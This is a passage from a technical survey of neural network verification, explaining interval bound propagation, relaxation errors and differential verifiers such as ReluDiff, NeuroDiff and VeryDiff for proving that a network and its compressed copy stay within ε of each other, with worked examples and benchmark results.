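W = [[0.707, 0.707], [0.707, −0.707]]

where 0.707 stands for 1/√2. Suppose the biases are large enough to keep every neuron positive, so that the ReLUs have no effect. Applying W twice returns any change in the input to its original value, so a small box of inputs is no larger after two layers than before. Interval bound propagation multiplies the radius by |W| at each layer, which enlarges it by a factor of √2. The computed box is therefore twice too wide after two layers and 1,024 times too wide after 20.

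*The Cost of Relaxation* (April 2026) studies this kind of growth for convex relaxations. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the upper edge of the triangle is the line q(z − l), with q = u/(u − l). Papamichail and colleagues replace every ReLU in a network f with this upper edge. Since the edges are straight, the result f̃ is a single affine map, which they call the fully relaxed network. They then bound the largest difference between f and f̃ in any output over the input region.

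Their lower bound is the distance at the origin, so the region must contain the origin. Their upper bound is the largest upper limit that interval bound propagation gives for any output, and it requires a ReLU on the last layer. On an interval [l, u] that includes zero, the ReLU and the upper edge both have the range [0, u], so interval propagation gives the same bounds for f and f̃. Each output therefore lies between zero and the same upper limit in both networks, so its two values cannot differ by more than that limit.

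The paper concludes that the distance grows exponentially with depth if, in every layer, every weight multiplied by its q has an absolute value of at least 1. This condition is very strong, but it does not guarantee exponential growth because positive and negative weights can cancel, as in the matrix [[1, 1], [−1, −1]], whose square is zero. The evidence for exponential growth comes mainly from the experiments.

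Papamichail and colleagues generated 30 random networks, one for each depth from 1 to 30 hidden layers. Each had 100 inputs, 10 outputs, between 2 and 100 neurons per hidden layer, and weights and biases drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. The relaxation covered inputs within 0.025 of the origin. Both bounds and the average distance between f and f̃ rose roughly exponentially with depth, and the average distance grew faster than the upper bound.

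The two bounds are better evidence than the average. The average comes from 100,000 inputs drawn from the whole cube [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰, but the relaxation is valid only within 0.025 of the origin. Almost all of these inputs fall outside that region, where the upper edges are no longer upper bounds. The experiment also uses only one network for each depth, and the widths vary at random. These networks do not meet the paper's condition either, because no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value and q is below 1 for unstable neurons. The growth presumably comes from adding up errors from many neurons in each layer.

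The paper's printed formula for interval bound propagation is also wrong. It uses only the positive weights for the lower limit and only the negative weights for the upper limit. For a box centred on zero, this would reduce every interval before the ReLU to a single point, the bias. The paper also bases its upper bound on the incorrect claim that propagation always finds the smallest enclosing interval, but the bound still holds because it only requires an interval that contains the outputs.

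### Growth with the size of the region

A larger region makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each of them. If a ReLU's input ranges over [c − r, c + r], the neuron is stable and has no error until r exceeds |c|. Beyond that, the triangle is tallest at zero, where its height is (r² − c²)/(2r). For c = 1, the height is 0.75 at r = 2 and 4.95 at r = 10, and for large r it is close to r/2.

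Papamichail and colleagues measured the combined effect on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, and one for clothing (Fashion MNIST) with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For each of the ten classes, they picked one image at random, increased the radius from 0 to 1 (the full range of pixel values) in steps of 0.1, and drew 10,000 inputs from each region. The average distance between the original and the fully relaxed network grew linearly with the radius for every class. The samples come from the regions that the relaxation covers, but an average is a poor guide to the worst case, and two shallow networks are a narrow basis for a general rule.

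The effect on the predicted class was more abrupt. The original and relaxed networks agreed up to a radius that depended on the class, then quickly began to disagree. From a radius of 0.5, they disagreed on nearly every sample. The 2τ rule may explain this. An error in the scores cannot change the class until it reaches half the top score's lead, so a steadily growing error has little effect at first and then affects many inputs at once.

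When a verifier relaxes both halves of a product network, each half adds its own error. These errors depend on the depth, the weights and the region, and they do not disappear as the two networks become more alike. The bound on the difference can therefore stay large even as the true difference approaches zero.

### How precise intervals can be in theory

The precision of an interval bound depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The difference in the running example, ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x), equals 0.1·ReLU(x). The second form needs only one neuron, and interval bound propagation on it gives the exact range, [0, 0.1].

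A theorem by Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, shows that a suitable form always exists, at least approximately. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any error δ > 0. Then there is a network N such that, for every box B in that set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and N#(B) is the interval that propagation gives for N. In other words, the computed interval extends past the true range by at most δ at either end. Baader and colleagues had already proved this for ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues extended it to all "squashable" activations, those from which one can build a non-decreasing function that levels off at two different values. ReLU qualifies, because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.

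The proof builds N explicitly. It cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/3 and lays a fine grid over the inputs. For each slice, it finds all the grid-aligned boxes on which f lies above the slice, and gives each box a small subnetwork that outputs nearly 1 inside the box and nearly 0 outside its immediate surroundings. N combines these outputs and adds up the slices. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with ten steps per input contains 55 intervals along each axis, so five inputs allow about 503 million boxes.

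Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient construction exists, under the standard assumption that the class coNP is not contained in NP. They consider estimating the range of a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. Guessing 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, but guaranteeing any smaller error is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems. A network with precise intervals would give the estimate in a single pass, so finding such a network must be hard too, even for someone who already has a robust network and only wants to rewrite it. The difference between two ReLU networks is a continuous function, so the theorem guarantees that some network with precise intervals approximates it, but nobody can expect to find one efficiently in general.

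There are also limits that no amount of computation can remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider just three points on a line: −2 and 2, where the output should be negative, and 0, where it should be positive. The network should have the correct sign within any distance r < 1 of each point. This is easy to achieve. For these three points, a general construction in the paper simplifies to

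f(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x + 4) + 1.5·ReLU(x + 2) − 2·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 4)

Between −1 and 1, this function equals 1 − |x|, so its true range on [−r, r] is [1 − r, 1], which is positive for every r < 1. Interval bound propagation gives [1 − 4r, 1 + 2r], so it can prove that the function is positive on [−r, r] only for r < 0.25.

Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that there is no feed-forward ReLU network for which interval propagation can verify all three signs for every r < 1. Any network with the correct signs must output exactly zero at −1 and 1, where the positive and negative regions meet. They show that for any such network, propagating some interval strictly between −1 and 1 gives a range that includes zero, although the true output there is positive. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which guarantees a network whose three signs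 can be verified for a fixed radius such as 0.99, because the function can then change sign in the gaps between the regions.

Interval proofs are more limited for networks with a single hidden layer. Suppose the points 2, 4, 6 and so on have labels that alternate between 1 and −1, and the network outputs exactly the right label at each point. For any radius α between 0 and 1, intervals cannot prove the correct signs within α of every point once there are 2/α + 5 points or more (with 2/α rounded up). At α = 0.5, nine points are too many. A single hidden layer is enough to classify such points correctly, so the limit concerns only what intervals can prove. For any number of these points and any α below 1, the approximation theorem guarantees that there is a deeper network that intervals can prove correct within α of every point.

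## Bounding the difference layer by layer

Two networks with nearly the same weights compute nearly the same value at every neuron when given the same input. A verifier can therefore bound the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons, starting at the inputs, where the difference is zero, and working forward one layer at a time. Paulsen and colleagues introduced this lock-step method with ReluDiff in 2020, and more recent tools still use its two basic rules, one for affine layers and one for ReLUs.

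ReluDiff pairs each neuron of the first network, f, with the neuron in the same position in the second, f′. For each pair, it computes intervals that bound the neuron's value in f, its value in f′, and the second value minus the first. It computes the first two intervals as a single-network verifier would, and uses them to calculate the third.

### The affine step

Consider one connection between two layers. Let a be the value that enters it in f and a′ the value that enters it in f′, and let w and w′ be the two weights. The connection passes on wa in one network and w′a′ in the other. Adding and subtracting w′a gives

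w′a′ − wa = w′(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)a

The first term is the difference from the previous layer, scaled by the second network's weight. The second term is the difference that this connection adds, which is the first network's value times the difference between the weights. The difference between the two neurons before the ReLU is the sum of these terms over all incoming connections, plus the difference between the biases.

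Suppose that a lies in [0, 10], that the analysis has already bounded a′ − a by [−0.01, 0.01], and that the weights are w = 2 and w′ = 2.001. The rule gives

2.001·[−0.01, 0.01] + 0.001·[0, 10] = [−0.02001, 0.03001]

Subtracting the range of wa from the range of w′a′ would give roughly [−20, 20.03]. Both calculations use the wide interval [0, 10], but the rule multiplies it by 0.001 instead of 2. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) explains that ReluDiff has the advantage because it takes differences before errors have accumulated, while range subtraction takes them after each network has accumulated its own errors.

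If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero at the first layer. The ReLU step keeps the difference at zero, so it stays zero through to the output. ReluDiff therefore needs only one forward pass to prove that a network equals its own copy.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of the same rule for zonotopes and adapts it to compare two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. Both runs use the same weights, so the weight difference is always zero, though the input difference may not be. Fukuda and colleagues also build on a method of this kind, in which an affine layer multiplies the difference from the previous layer by the shared weights.

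### The ReLU step

Let n and n′ be the values of a pair of neurons before the ReLU, with n in [l, u] and n′ in [l′, u′]. Let d = n′ − n be their difference, which the affine step has bounded by [d_l, d_u]. The aim is to bound ReLU(n′) − ReLU(n).

Each neuron is inactive (never positive in the region), active (always positive) or unstable, so there are nine cases:

| Neuron in f | Inactive in f′ | Active in f′ | Unstable in f′ |
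|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 | n′ | [0, u′] |
| Active | −n | d | max(−n, d) |
| Unstable | [−u, 0] | min(n′, d) | Between 0 and d, and within [−u, u′] |

When both neurons are stable, the result is exact, and ReluDiff can keep it as an expression in the inputs. In the other five cases, it has to use plain numbers for at least one end of the interval. If one neuron is inactive and the other unstable, the bound is the range of the unstable neuron's output, negated if that neuron is in f.

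The two entries with max and min come from rewriting one neuron in terms of the other. Suppose the neuron in f is active and the one in f′ is unstable. Substituting n′ = n + d gives

ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n) = max(0, n + d) − n = max(−n, d)

In other words, the output changes by d unless that would take it below zero, since a neuron cannot lose more than its current value. To apply this to intervals, ReluDiff takes the larger of the two lower ends and the larger of the two upper ends:

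[max(−u, d_l), max(−l, d_u)]

For example, let n lie in [1, 3] and d in [−2, 0.5], so that n′ lies in [−1, 3.5]. Subtracting the output ranges gives [0, 3.5] − [1, 3] = [−3, 2.5]. The new formula gives [max(−3, −2), max(−1, 0.5)] = [−2, 0.5].

If the neuron in f is unstable and the one in f′ is active, the substitution is n = n′ − d:

ReLU(n′) − ReLU(n′ − d) = n′ − max(0, n′ − d) = min(n′, d)

Here the output cannot gain more than the value it ends up with. The interval is [min(l′, d_l), min(u′, d_u)].

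When both neurons are unstable, neither ReLU drops out of the formula. But the slope of a ReLU is always 0 or 1, so it can shrink a difference but never enlarge it or change its sign. The output difference must therefore lie between 0 and d. It also cannot be below −u, because the first output is at most u and the second is at least zero, and for the same reason it cannot be above u′. This gives the following bounds:

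- The lower end is 0 if d_l ≥ 0, and otherwise max(−u, d_l).
- The upper end is 0 if d_u ≤ 0, and otherwise min(u′, d_u).

The main algorithm in the ReluDiff paper uses a looser upper bound, which is d_u when d cannot be negative and u′ when d can have either sign. The tighter min(u′, d_u) appears in a footnote, where Paulsen and colleagues explain that they had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper. They prove it in an appendix.

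### The one-neuron example

The footnote matters a lot for the pair f(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and f′(x) = ReLU(2x), with x in [−1, 1]. ReluDiff subtracts the first network from the second, so the true difference is in [−0.1, 0] and the signs are reversed from the earlier calculation.

The inputs are equal, so the old difference is zero and the affine step gives d = −0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both neurons are unstable, with u = 2.1 and u′ = 2. The output difference is therefore at least max(−2.1, −0.1) = −0.1 and at most min(2, 0.1) = 0.1. This interval is 0.2 wide, while range subtraction gives one 4.1 wide. With the looser upper bound from the main algorithm, the interval would be [−0.1, 2].

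The bound [−0.1, 0.1] is still twice as wide as it should be. The difference d is positive only when x is negative, and then both neurons output zero. The interval for d does not record which inputs produce which values, so the analysis has to allow for the impossible case where both neurons are active and d is 0.1.

### The two-input example

Now take the small network from the range-subtraction example, with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], and its copy with weights rounded to whole numbers. The first neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the copy. Both weights rise by 0.1, so the difference before the ReLU is

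0.1·[4, 6] + 0.1·[1, 5] = [0.5, 1.1]

The second neuron computes 1.1x₁ + x₂ in the original and x₁ + x₂ in the copy. Only the first weight changes, so the difference is −0.1·[4, 6] = [−0.6, −0.4].

The second neuron is active in both networks, so its difference passes through the ReLU unchanged as −0.1x₁. The first neuron is unstable in both. Its difference before the ReLU is never negative, so after the ReLU the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is min(10, 1.1) = 1.1. Subtracting the first neuron's output ranges in the two networks, [0, 10] and [0, 9.3], would have given the wider interval [−9.3, 10].

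The interval [0, 1.1] is as tight as possible. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, both neurons are off and the difference is 0. At x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, they output 0.9 and 2, which differ by 1.1. But ReluDiff has lost the expression 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which would have let later layers cancel this difference against others that depend on the same inputs.

To see how the interval moves on from here, suppose that a connection multiplies this neuron's output by 2.1 in the original and by 2 in the copy. By the affine rule it contributes

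2·[0, 1.1] − 0.1·[0, 9.3] = [−0.93, 2.2]

to the next difference. With range subtraction, the contribution would be [0, 20] − [0, 19.53] = [−19.53, 20].

After the second hidden layer and the output layer, Paulsen and colleagues get the interval [−0.53, 6.81]. It is 7.34 wide, compared with 48.69 for range subtraction, but it still proves ε-equivalence only for ε above 6.81.

Paulsen and Wang use a similar network with both inputs in [−2, 2]. Range subtraction gives [−21.83, 21.12] on this network, even with a better single-network verifier, while ReluDiff gives [−3.1101, 2.5600]. They bound the first neuron's difference after the ReLU by [−0.4, 0.4]. The upper end of 0.4 requires the upper bound from the footnote, since the main algorithm would give 8.

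### Results on 842 problems

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, three MNIST classifiers of handwritten digits, and one that recognizes human activities from smartphone sensor data. They made the second network of each pair by reducing the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. For each problem, ReluDiff had to prove that the two networks' scores for one target label differ by less than ε everywhere in an input region.

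For ACAS Xu, where scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, ε was 0.05. The regions came from earlier work verifying the same networks. For the digit classifiers, where scores are typically between −10 and 10, ε was 1. Half of the digit problems let every pixel of a test image vary by 3 grey levels out of 255, and the other half let three randomly chosen pixels take any value. For the activity network, ε was 0.25, and each of the 561 inputs could vary by 0.1.

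Paulsen and colleagues compared ReluDiff with ReluVal and DeepPoly, which they ran on product networks. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem. ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 properties, ReluVal 413 and DeepPoly 322.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by ReluDiff | Proved by ReluVal | Proved by DeepPoly | Total time, ReluDiff | Total time, ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 | 13.3 h | 41.3 h |
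| Digits, 3 layers of 100, all pixels | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 | 29 s | 26.5 h |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512, all pixels | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78 s | 50 h |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024, all pixels | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 39.3 h | 50 h |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 s | 33 s |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 79 s | 12 min |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 5 min | 25.6 h |
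| Human activity, 1 layer of 500 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 29 s | 50 h |

The total times count each timeout as 30 minutes, so a total of 50 hours for 100 problems means the tool solved none of them. ReluVal's times would have been longer without the limit.

All the tools handled the three-pixel problems fairly easily, though ReluVal and DeepPoly were often much slower. The gap was widest when every input could vary. ReluVal relies on splitting the input region, which probably helps little when there are 784 inputs to choose from. ReluDiff proved all 100 problems on each of the two smaller digit networks in under 80 seconds. Of its 97 unresolved problems, 78 were on the largest digit network and the other 19 were from ACAS Xu.

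Paulsen and colleagues also compared the bounds that the tools computed in one forward pass over the largest digit network, before any splitting. ReluDiff's bounds were nearly 100 times as tight as ReluVal's and about 10 times as tight as DeepPoly's. DeepPoly approximates individual ReLUs more carefully than ReluDiff does, so the improvement over DeepPoly must come from tracking the difference directly.

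Tighter bounds also reduce the amount of splitting. On one ACAS Xu property, checked for 42 networks, ReluVal had to verify more than 66 million subregions and ReluDiff about 66,000. ReluDiff took 47 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours and still left eight networks unresolved. Some of this gain may come from the fact that ReluDiff tries to split the inputs that most affect the difference.

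These are good results, but the compression is mild. A 16-bit float keeps about three significant decimal digits, so most weights change by a tenth of a percent or less. The method also accepts pruned and retrained networks, but Paulsen and colleagues didn't test any. Because they bounded only one score per problem, their proofs for the classifiers don't show that the predicted class stays the same.

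### Which networks can be compared

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other, so the two networks must have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each. Paulsen and Wang point out that a pruned network can still meet this requirement if removed connections are kept with weight zero and removed neurons are kept with all their incoming weights set to zero. Teuber and colleagues similarly handle layers of unequal width by adding rows of zeros to the narrower one. Their method still requires equal depth, so it cannot directly compare a network with a student that has fewer layers.

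The two networks can use different activation functions if someone works out a rule for bounding the difference between that pair of functions. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* gives such a rule for networks in which a polynomial replaces the original activation. Its bound combines the largest gap between the two functions with limits on the slope of the original.

For ReluDiff to give tight bounds, the two networks' neurons have to match up as well as their architectures. Let f compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and let f′ be the same network with its two hidden neurons swapped. Both compute the same function, but ReluDiff pairs ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x), whose weights differ by 2. For x in [−1, 1], each pair gets a difference bound of [−1, 1], and the output gets [−2, 2]. Range subtraction gives the same output bound. Two networks trained separately from different random starting points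 could easily have this problem. Pruning, quantization and light retraining usually avoid it because they leave each neuron in its place.

When the weights are very different, the layer-by-layer bound can even be worse than range subtraction. Suppose a and a′ both lie in [0, 1], the bound on their difference is [−1, 1], and the weights are w = 1 and w′ = −1. The affine rule gives

−1·[−1, 1] − 2·[0, 1] = [−3, 1]

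while subtracting the ranges gives [−1, 0] − [0, 1] = [−2, 0]. The rule counts a twice, once inside the old difference and once on its own, and interval arithmetic treats the two as independent. Both intervals are sound, so a tool could compute both and keep the overlap.

### Loss of precision at unstable neurons

Even for well-matched networks, ReluDiff loses information whenever a neuron is unstable, because it replaces the expression for the difference with a numeric interval. Later layers treat each of these intervals as independent of everything else, so the dependency problem returns, although it now affects a small difference instead of two wide ranges.

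If both networks use the layer with entries of ±0.707 twenty times in a row, with every neuron active, and the differences entering the first of these layers are plain intervals, the difference bounds end up 1,024 times too wide. The ranges of a single network become too wide by the same factor.

The difference bounds also get worse as the region grows. Paulsen and Wang measured this on the largest digit network, using ReluDiff+, a version of ReluDiff that computes tighter ranges for individual neurons. When each pixel could vary by 3 grey levels, the average bound on the output difference after one forward pass was 0.59, low enough to prove equivalence for ε = 1. At 4 grey levels it was 1.02, and at 8 it was 3.80. From 3 to 8 grey levels, the perturbation grew by a factor of 2.7 and the bound by a factor of 6.4.

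Splitting can make up for only some of this. When 15 pixels of an image could take any value, ReluDiff+ proved all 100 problems within the 30-minute limit. With 21 free pixels it proved 30, and with 27 it proved none. Reducing ε also leaves more cases unresolved. On one region that Paulsen and Wang tested for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, ReluDiff+ proved 44 of them equivalent to their truncated copies for ε = 0.05, but only 15 for ε = 0.01. NeuroDiff, which keeps some of the expressions through unstable neurons, proved 41 of the 45 for ε = 0.01, so the property held in at least 26 of the 30 cases that ReluDiff+ left unresolved.

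## Keeping track of shared inputs with symbolic bounds and zonotopes

After an unstable neuron, ReluDiff keeps only a numeric interval for the difference. Its successor, NeuroDiff, keeps linear expressions in the inputs instead, and a newer tool, VeryDiff, does something similar with zonotopes.

### Sloped bounds on the difference

Let d be the difference between two paired neurons before the ReLU, and suppose it ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. If both neurons are unstable, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d. ReluDiff turns this into an interval with fixed ends, while Paulsen and Wang enclose it between two sloped lines:

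upper = u(d − l)/(u − l)

lower = l(u − d)/(u − l)

The upper line rises from 0 at d = l to u at d = u, so it is never below 0 or d. The lower line rises from l to 0 over the same range, so it is never above 0 or d. Since d is an expression in the inputs, both lines are also expressions in the inputs. Fukuda and colleagues describe the same pair of lines in RaVeN, a verifier that compares several runs of one network.

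In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and f′(x) = ReLU(2x), with x in [−1, 1]. Before the ReLU, the difference is d = 0.1x, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. After the ReLU, the difference lies between the lines 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05.

The range of this expression over all x is still [−0.1, 0.1], the same as ReluDiff's bound, so nothing improves if the network ends here. But the expression puts the difference in [−0.1, 0] at x = −1 and in [0, 0.1] at x = 1, and a later layer can use that. Suppose each network has a second hidden neuron, ReLU(x + 2) in f and ReLU(1.05x + 2) in f′, and the output adds the two neurons. The second neuron is always active, so it contributes −0.05x to the difference. With plain intervals, the output difference is

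[−0.1, 0.1] + [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.15, 0.15]

With the expression, the terms in x cancel and leave [−0.05, 0.05], a third of the width. (The true difference is 0.05|x|, which lies in [0, 0.05].)

If d never changes sign, one of the bounds is d itself. In the two-input example with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], NeuroDiff therefore keeps 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ as the upper bound for the first neuron, while ReluDiff keeps only the number 1.1.

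The bounds can also be tighter when only one of the neurons is unstable. In the earlier case, the neuron in f is active with n in [1, 3], the neuron in f′ is unstable, and d = n′ − n lies in [−2, 0.5]. The output difference is max(−n, d), which is at least d, and NeuroDiff's upper line is 0.6d + 0.2. At d = −2 the difference must therefore lie in [−2, −1], whereas ReluDiff's upper bound is 0.5.

### Naming the remaining error

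Sloped bounds still contain some error, and later layers can multiply it. Suppose one path through the next layers multiplies the difference 0.05x ± 0.05 by 2, another multiplies it by −1.9, and an output neuron adds the results. The exact answer is 0.1 times the difference. But a tool that combines the lower and upper lines separately must allow for the error being at opposite extremes on the two paths, so it gets 0.005x ± 0.195.

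NeuroDiff's second technique represents the difference with a variable v and treats v as if it were another input. The two paths then give 2v − 1.9v = 0.1v. When the tool replaces v with its bounds, the result is 0.005x ± 0.005.

Each new variable makes the matrices larger and slows the analysis. If a neuron's difference already depends on v, giving that neuron a new variable w would put v in the bounds of w, and NeuroDiff would have to substitute one into the other repeatedly. To avoid this, it replaces v with its bounds before creating w, so v can no longer cancel in later layers. Paulsen and Wang therefore create variables only for a limited number of unstable neurons, starting with the earliest layers, where errors have the most time to grow.

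On their own two-input example, with both inputs in [−2, 2], the two techniques improve the bounds as follows:

| Method | Interval for the difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Range subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] | 5.67 |
| Sloped bounds | [−1.97, 1.42] | 3.39 |
| Sloped bounds and one variable | [−1.65, 1.18] | 2.83 |

### What NeuroDiff gained

Paulsen and Wang compared NeuroDiff with ReluDiff+ on the networks from the ReluDiff experiments, again with weights truncated to 16 bits. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and ε = 0.05, both tools proved nearly everything. For ε = 0.01, the results in their table add up to 138 proofs out of 143 for NeuroDiff and 91 for ReluDiff+. (The paper's text gives the difference as 53 proofs instead of 47.) On one property, NeuroDiff proved all 42 networks equivalent to their truncated copies in 3.8 seconds. ReluDiff+ proved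 37 of them and took two and a half hours, almost all of it on the five that timed out.

The largest digit network shows how much each technique contributes. These are the average bounds on the output difference after one forward pass, without any splitting:

| Change allowed per pixel (grey levels) | ReluDiff+ | Sloped bounds only | Variables only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
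| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

At 8 grey levels, variables alone barely tighten the bound, but adding them to the sloped bounds nearly halves it. This is probably because the method eventually has to replace each variable with its bounds, and if those are plain numbers, they lose the dependence on the input. With both techniques, the bound is about 2.9 times as tight as ReluDiff+'s at every perturbation size.

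Tighter bounds also make it possible to verify larger input regions. When 21 pixels of an image could take any value, NeuroDiff proved all 100 problems, while ReluDiff+ proved 30. With 27 free pixels, NeuroDiff proved 83 and ReluDiff+ proved none.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of errors more systematically. It describes each neuron by a formula

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where c is the centre and each noise symbol e can take any value in [−1, 1]. The neuron's range is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the g's. If two neurons have a symbol in common, it must have the same value in both formulas.

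Every input starts with its own symbol. Affine layers only add and scale formulas in these symbols, so they lose no precision. The layer with entries of ±0.707 made plain intervals 1,024 times too wide after 20 repetitions, but the formulas give the exact range as long as every neuron is active.

An unstable ReLU does cause a loss. The zonotope method encloses its graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), where [l, u] is now the neuron's input range, and adds a new symbol for the position between the lines. In the running example x is simply e₁, and the two neurons become

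ReLU(2.1x): 0.525 + 1.05e₁ + 0.525e₂

ReLU(2x): 0.5 + e₁ + 0.5e₃

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives 0.025 + 0.05e₁ + 0.525e₂ − 0.5e₃, which lies in [−1.05, 1.1]. This is about half as wide as the interval from range subtraction, [−2, 2.1], because the terms in e₁ nearly cancel. The error terms in e₂ and e₃ do not cancel because they are separate symbols, so ordinary zonotopes have the same weakness as other convex relaxations of a product network.

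### Three zonotopes in lock-step

VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues presented in 2025, propagates three zonotopes together: Z for the first network, Z′ for the second, and a differential zonotope D for the first minus the second. Both networks receive the same input, so D starts at zero. At an affine layer with weights W and biases b in the first network and W′ and b′ in the second, it becomes

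W·D + (W − W′)·Z′ + (b − b′)

This is ReluDiff's rule with the roles of the networks swapped, but each term is now a formula in shared symbols. That removes the double counting that could make ReluDiff worse than range subtraction. In the earlier example, a and a′ both lie in [0, 1] and the weights are 1 and −1. If a is 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and a′ is 0.5 + 0.5e₂, the rule gives

(0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂) + 2(0.5 + 0.5e₂) = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂

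which has the exact range [0, 2]. The interval version gives [−1, 3].

For the ReLU step, let n and n′ be the values of two paired neurons before the ReLU, and let d = n − n′ be their difference, as given by D. VeryDiff uses these formulas for the difference after the ReLU:

| Neuron in f | Inactive in f′ | Active in f′ | Unstable in f′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 | −n′ | −r′ |
| Active | n | d | d + sn′ − m + me |
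| Unstable | r | d − sn + m + me | k(d − l) − h + he |

Here r and r′ are the formulas that Z and Z′ already contain for the outputs of unstable neurons, and e is a new noise symbol.

The two cases with one active and one unstable neuron use the identity ReLU(n) = n + ReLU(−n). If the neuron in f is unstable and the one in f′ is active, the output difference is d + ReLU(−n). The term ReLU(−n) is nonzero only where n is negative, and VeryDiff encloses it between two parallel lines. If the unstable neuron ranges over [l, u], the lines have slope −s and are 2m apart vertically, where s = −l/(u − l) and m = su/2. For a neuron that ranges over [−0.1, 10], m is about 0.05, so a neuron that barely drops below zero adds very little error.

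In the last case, where both neurons are unstable, l and u are the lower and upper bounds on d. When l is negative and u is positive, k = u/(u − l), and h is half the larger of −l and u. The running example has l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so k = 0.5 and h = 0.05. The formula gives 0.05x ± 0.05, the same band as NeuroDiff's. Its range is 0.2 wide, compared with 2.15 for the ordinary zonotopes.

For a single pair of unstable neurons, NeuroDiff's lines are never looser than VeryDiff's band and can be tighter, because VeryDiff's zonotope requires the band's edges to be parallel. If d ranges from −1 to 3, NeuroDiff's lower line is at −1 when d = −1, but VeryDiff's band extends down to −3. VeryDiff's advantage comes in later layers, because it keeps a separate symbol for every error through to the output. NeuroDiff can assign symbols to only some of its errors and loses old symbols when it creates new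 ones.

Like ReluDiff, VeryDiff does badly when the paired neurons do not match. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and a copy with its two hidden neurons swapped, VeryDiff's formulas give x ± 1 and −x ± 1 for the differences between paired neurons, so the bound on the output difference is [−2, 2]. Subtracting the two networks' ordinary zonotopes gives [−1, 1].

### VeryDiff's results on ε-equivalence

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned networks. Pruning is a harsher change than truncating the weights to 16 bits. Every output of the pruned copy had to stay within ε of the original's. The ACAS Xu copies had lost 5% to 30% of their neurons, and ε was 0.05. The digit classifier had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, its copy had lost 5% of them, and ε was 1. Each tool had two minutes per query on a single processor thread.

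| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

Marabou is a general verifier like α,β-CROWN, and both analysed product networks. NNEquiv is an earlier equivalence checker. VeryDiff left 3 of the 306 ACAS Xu queries and 287 of the 701 digit queries unresolved. On the digits, it proved twice as many properties as α,β-CROWN but found little more than half as many counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples because it starts with an adversarial attack, a targeted search for inputs that break the property, which VeryDiff lacks. They also had to adapt α,β-CROWN to run on a single thread, which may have reduced its performance.

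To find out how much the differential zonotope contributes, they switched it off and let VeryDiff subtract Z′ from Z. The number of digit proofs fell from 352 to 23, so the differential zonotope increased it by 1,430%. Without it, the tool proved nothing at all on the larger input regions. (The paper's counterexample counts for this comparison are higher than the number of queries, so they are probably wrong.)

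On ACAS Xu, however, VeryDiff proved 149 properties without the differential zonotope and 150 with it, and the typical query took slightly longer with it. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on these networks must therefore come from something else. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so VeryDiff can make up for loose bounds by splitting the input region, which is much harder with the 784 inputs of a digit image.

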